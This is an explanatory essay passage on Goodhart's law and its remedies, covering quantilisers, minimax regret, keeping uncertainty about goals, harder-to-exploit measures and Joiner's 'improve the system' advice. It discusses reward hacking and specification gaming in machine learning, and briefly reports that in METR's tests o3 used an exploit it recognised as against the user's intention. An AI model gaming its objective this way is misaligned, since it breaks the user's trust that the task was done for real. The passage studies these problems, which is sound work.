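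Taylor proved that if harm is never negative, a quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This is because the quantiliser picks any action at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does.

For example, suppose friends recommend a large number of flats, and one in 50 has serious damp that the household's score ignores. Damp takes 100 points off a flat's value. The expected harm from picking one of these flats at random is 100/50 = 2 points. If the household instead picks at random from the top-scoring tenth (q = 0.1), the expected harm is at most ten times as much, or 20 points. It reaches 20 only if every damp flat scores in the top tenth, which would make one in five of the flats there damp.

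Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the score improves. If the flats score 50 on average and the top tenth score 75, picking at random gives an expected value of 50 − 2 = 48, and the quantiliser gives at least 75 − 20 = 55. If the household instead picks from the top 1%, which scores 85 on average, every flat in that group could be damp, so the expected value could be as low as 85 − 100 = −15.

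Satisficing is closely related. If flats appear in random order, taking the first one above a minimum is the same as picking at random from all the flats above it. The rare typing errors therefore also show what happens as q gets smaller.

| Flats the household picks from | Share overrated | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.7 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Top 0.2% | 50% | 1.7 |
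| Top 0.1% | about 100% | 0.0 |

The share of overrated flats grows by a factor of exactly 1/q, because they all have extremely high scores. This is the worst case that Taylor's limit allows, yet choosing from the top 1% still works well. The household would not know that 1% was the best fraction, but any fraction from 10% to 0.2% would give it a decent flat.

### When a quantiliser fails

The limit on harm assumes that the proxy may overrate actions but never underrates them by much. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined cases where this assumption fails. If the proxy can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only copying the trusted distribution exactly has a guarantee. Rare windfalls in that distribution may balance rare disasters, and picking from the actions the proxy rates highest could keep the disasters and lose the windfalls.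 If the hidden losses have a known limit but the hidden gains do not, either full optimisation or pure copying has the best guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the trusted distribution. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. A system trained to maximise the proxy leaned so far that it fell over. The quantilisers did better than the maximising system on all three tasks. Compared with a system that simply copied people, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 did clearly better on the hopping task, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. Carey points out that a quantiliser trained on a limited number of recordings only approximates the ideal one.

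A quantiliser's safety depends on its trusted distribution. If people's ordinary actions are often disastrous, selecting from them is dangerous too. MIRI also reports that quantilisers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. If a disaster takes three unusual choices in a row, and a quantiliser with q = 0.1 makes each up to ten times as likely, the disaster becomes up to 1,000 times as likely.

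AI developers already use related methods. According to Marklund and colleagues, they often keep a language model close to its earlier version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. Both methods also limit how useful the system can become. Similarly, a quantiliser that chooses from ordinary attempts to cure a disease will probably not find a cure that nobody would have tried.

### Keeping several candidate goals

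A household that isn't sure about its weights can keep several versions of its goal and choose a flat that does acceptably well on all of them. For example, it might score flats A, B and C by its full set of weights, then by commute alone, then by cost alone.

| Candidate goal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 43.5 | 66 | 57.5 |
| Commute alone | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Cost alone | 40 | 70 | 100 |

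The regret from choosing an option depends on the candidate goal. If only cost matters, for example, choosing A instead of C gives a regret of 60.

| Regret if the goal is | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 22.5 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Commute alone | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Cost alone | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| **Worst regret** | **60** | **50** | **100** |

The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the option whose worst regret is smallest, which is B. Carey's analysis of quantilisers uses a slightly different standard, which compares options by their lowest value across the possible goals. B is also best by that standard, since its lowest score is 50, compared with 40 for A and 0 for C.

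The result depends on which goals the household includes. If it removes the commute-alone goal, C's worst regret drops to 8.5 while B's is 30, so the rule chooses C. Including a goal that nobody believes in can therefore change which option the rule chooses. The scores also have to be comparable, because the rule treats 50 points of commute as equal to 50 points of cost. If the household can judge how likely each goal is to be right, averaging makes better use of what it knows. With an 80% chance that the full weights are right and 10% for each of the others, B averages 64.8, C 56 and A 48.8.

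Machine-learning researchers have tried both approaches. Neth mentions work that trains a system to do well on a set of proxies at once. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes training a system against the worst reward function still consistent with the proxy. But several proxies can all leave out the same thing. If none of the household's candidate goals includes damp, comparing them will not stop the household from choosing a damp flat.

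A machine can also remain uncertain about its user's goal and learn more as it works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite an argument by Eckersley that a machine's objective should always include some uncertainty. One advantage is that uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask the user before acting. Suppose it estimates that a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the user knows which case is true and can veto the plan, asking first is worth 8 on average, minus the trouble of answering.

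This assumes that the user understands the plan well enough to judge it. The machine also has to pursue the user's goal, and uncertainty alone does not ensure that it will. In METR's tests, o3 could identify its exploit as contrary to the user's intention but had used it anyway.

### Measures that are harder to exploit

When other people pursue the measure, its designer can also make it harder to exploit. Manheim discusses several ways to do this, each with drawbacks.

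*Diversification* means measuring more things. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, art and science don't affect it. Manheim suggests that even a crude measure, such as time spent in art lessons, would reduce the pressure to cut them. This follows from the theorem on omitted features, since a feature included in the proxy no longer has to fall to its minimum. But extra measures don't help if people can exploit them all in the same way. Adding a science test to a reading test won't stop a teacher from giving pupils the answers. Extra tests also take up lesson time.

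*Secrecy* prevents people from working towards the exact measure. Schools keep exam questions secret for this reason. Secrecy works only if people still understand the goal, since pupils can't study for an exam if they don't know its subject. People also work out a secret measure once they see who gets rewarded, so the measure needs to change regularly.

*Randomisation* makes exploitation less rewarding. Suppose a ministry tests one of five subjects. A school that knows the subject in advance can drill pupils on it and neglect the others. If the ministry draws the subject by lot just before the test, drilling pupils on one subject helps the school only one time in five. But a school may do badly because of an unlucky draw, which seems unfair.

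*Judging afterwards* means choosing the measure once the work is finished, so the judge can disregard any result that people have obviously manipulated. This gives the judge a lot of power and makes it easy for them to justify a decision they have already made. Manheim recommends agreeing on a list of measures beforehand and setting only their weights afterwards, preferably with an outsider deciding. But feedback then comes late, which makes it less useful for learning.

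People can judge qualities that numbers don't capture. For example, programmers can judge whether a colleague's code was written carefully or just quickly. But some people will try to please the raters instead of improving their work, and colleagues who compete for the same bonus may rate each other unfairly.

Before introducing a measure, its designer can spend an hour imagining how to cheat it. This would probably have shown the officials who paid a bounty for rat tails that a rat can survive without its tail. The designer should also check regularly for side effects. A company that rewards sales can watch whether customers come back, since pushy selling should reduce repeat purchases. If the likely harm is greater than the benefit, it may be best not to use a measure at all.

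Manheim supports these suggestions with arguments and examples, not with trials that compare them. The suggestions also conflict with one another. Secret or random measures are harder to exploit, but people may trust them less, and public bodies may have a legal duty to be transparent.

### Giving people a way to improve

Chin argues in the Commoncog essay that Goodhart's law has little practical use because it describes a problem but not a solution. He prefers a list by Brian Joiner, which the statistician Donald Wheeler popularised. It contains three things people can do when under pressure to reach a number: improve the system, distort the system or distort the data.

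Suppose a factory has to produce 10,000 items a month. In a good month, the foreman may hold some back to count towards the next month's target, which distorts the system. In a bad month, he may unpack finished items from the warehouse and send them past the automatic counter again, which distorts the data. Managers can make both tricks harder, but that will not increase production. If the foreman has no time, money or authority to improve the factory, he can only miss the target or find another trick.

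People also need to know what to improve. A sales team can't simply decide to win 100 new customers, but it can hold more online seminars and see over several months whether sales rise. Chin therefore recommends finding out which activities affect the result before setting targets for them. Amazon's managers do this in a weekly meeting, where they review 400 to 500 measures in 60 to 90 minutes and mostly discuss the ones their teams can directly influence. The finance department checks the figures, and its leaders told it to have no stake in whether the figures look good.

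The evidence from Amazon is limited because it comes from the company's former executives, one of whom Chin has worked with, and there is no comparison with similar companies that held no such meetings. Chin also says the ideas probably won't work for broad social policy. Still, his main point fits the better studies of targets, in which real improvement was common where people could do something about poor performance.

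His is a fair criticism of the popular slogan, but less fair to later work on the law. Knowing whether a measure failed because of honest errors, an unfamiliar range or deliberate manipulation helps in choosing a remedy. For example, shrinking estimates can correct for honest errors, but it will not stop a foreman from counting the same items twice.

*Signaling and meaning in organizational analytics* describes a company, Beta Corp., that scored its staff on a measure called TechMetric. A low score could mean a missed promotion or remedial training, but a high one brought little except freedom from scrutiny. The score had little connection to sales, which paid for salaries and bonuses, so few people had a reason to correct it, and staff manipulated it instead. The researchers saw managers send people with low scores for advice to the colleagues who manipulated it most.

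Another solution is to stop measuring how people do their work. The management blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* recommends agreeing on the output and the resources and leaving the method to the people responsible. It argues that worrying about Goodhart's law is often a sign that a manager is interfering too much, and that the law affects neither outputs nor resources. This is too optimistic about outputs, which can leave out as much as any other measure. The English hospital that neglected its existing eye patients, for example, was free to choose how to meet its target.
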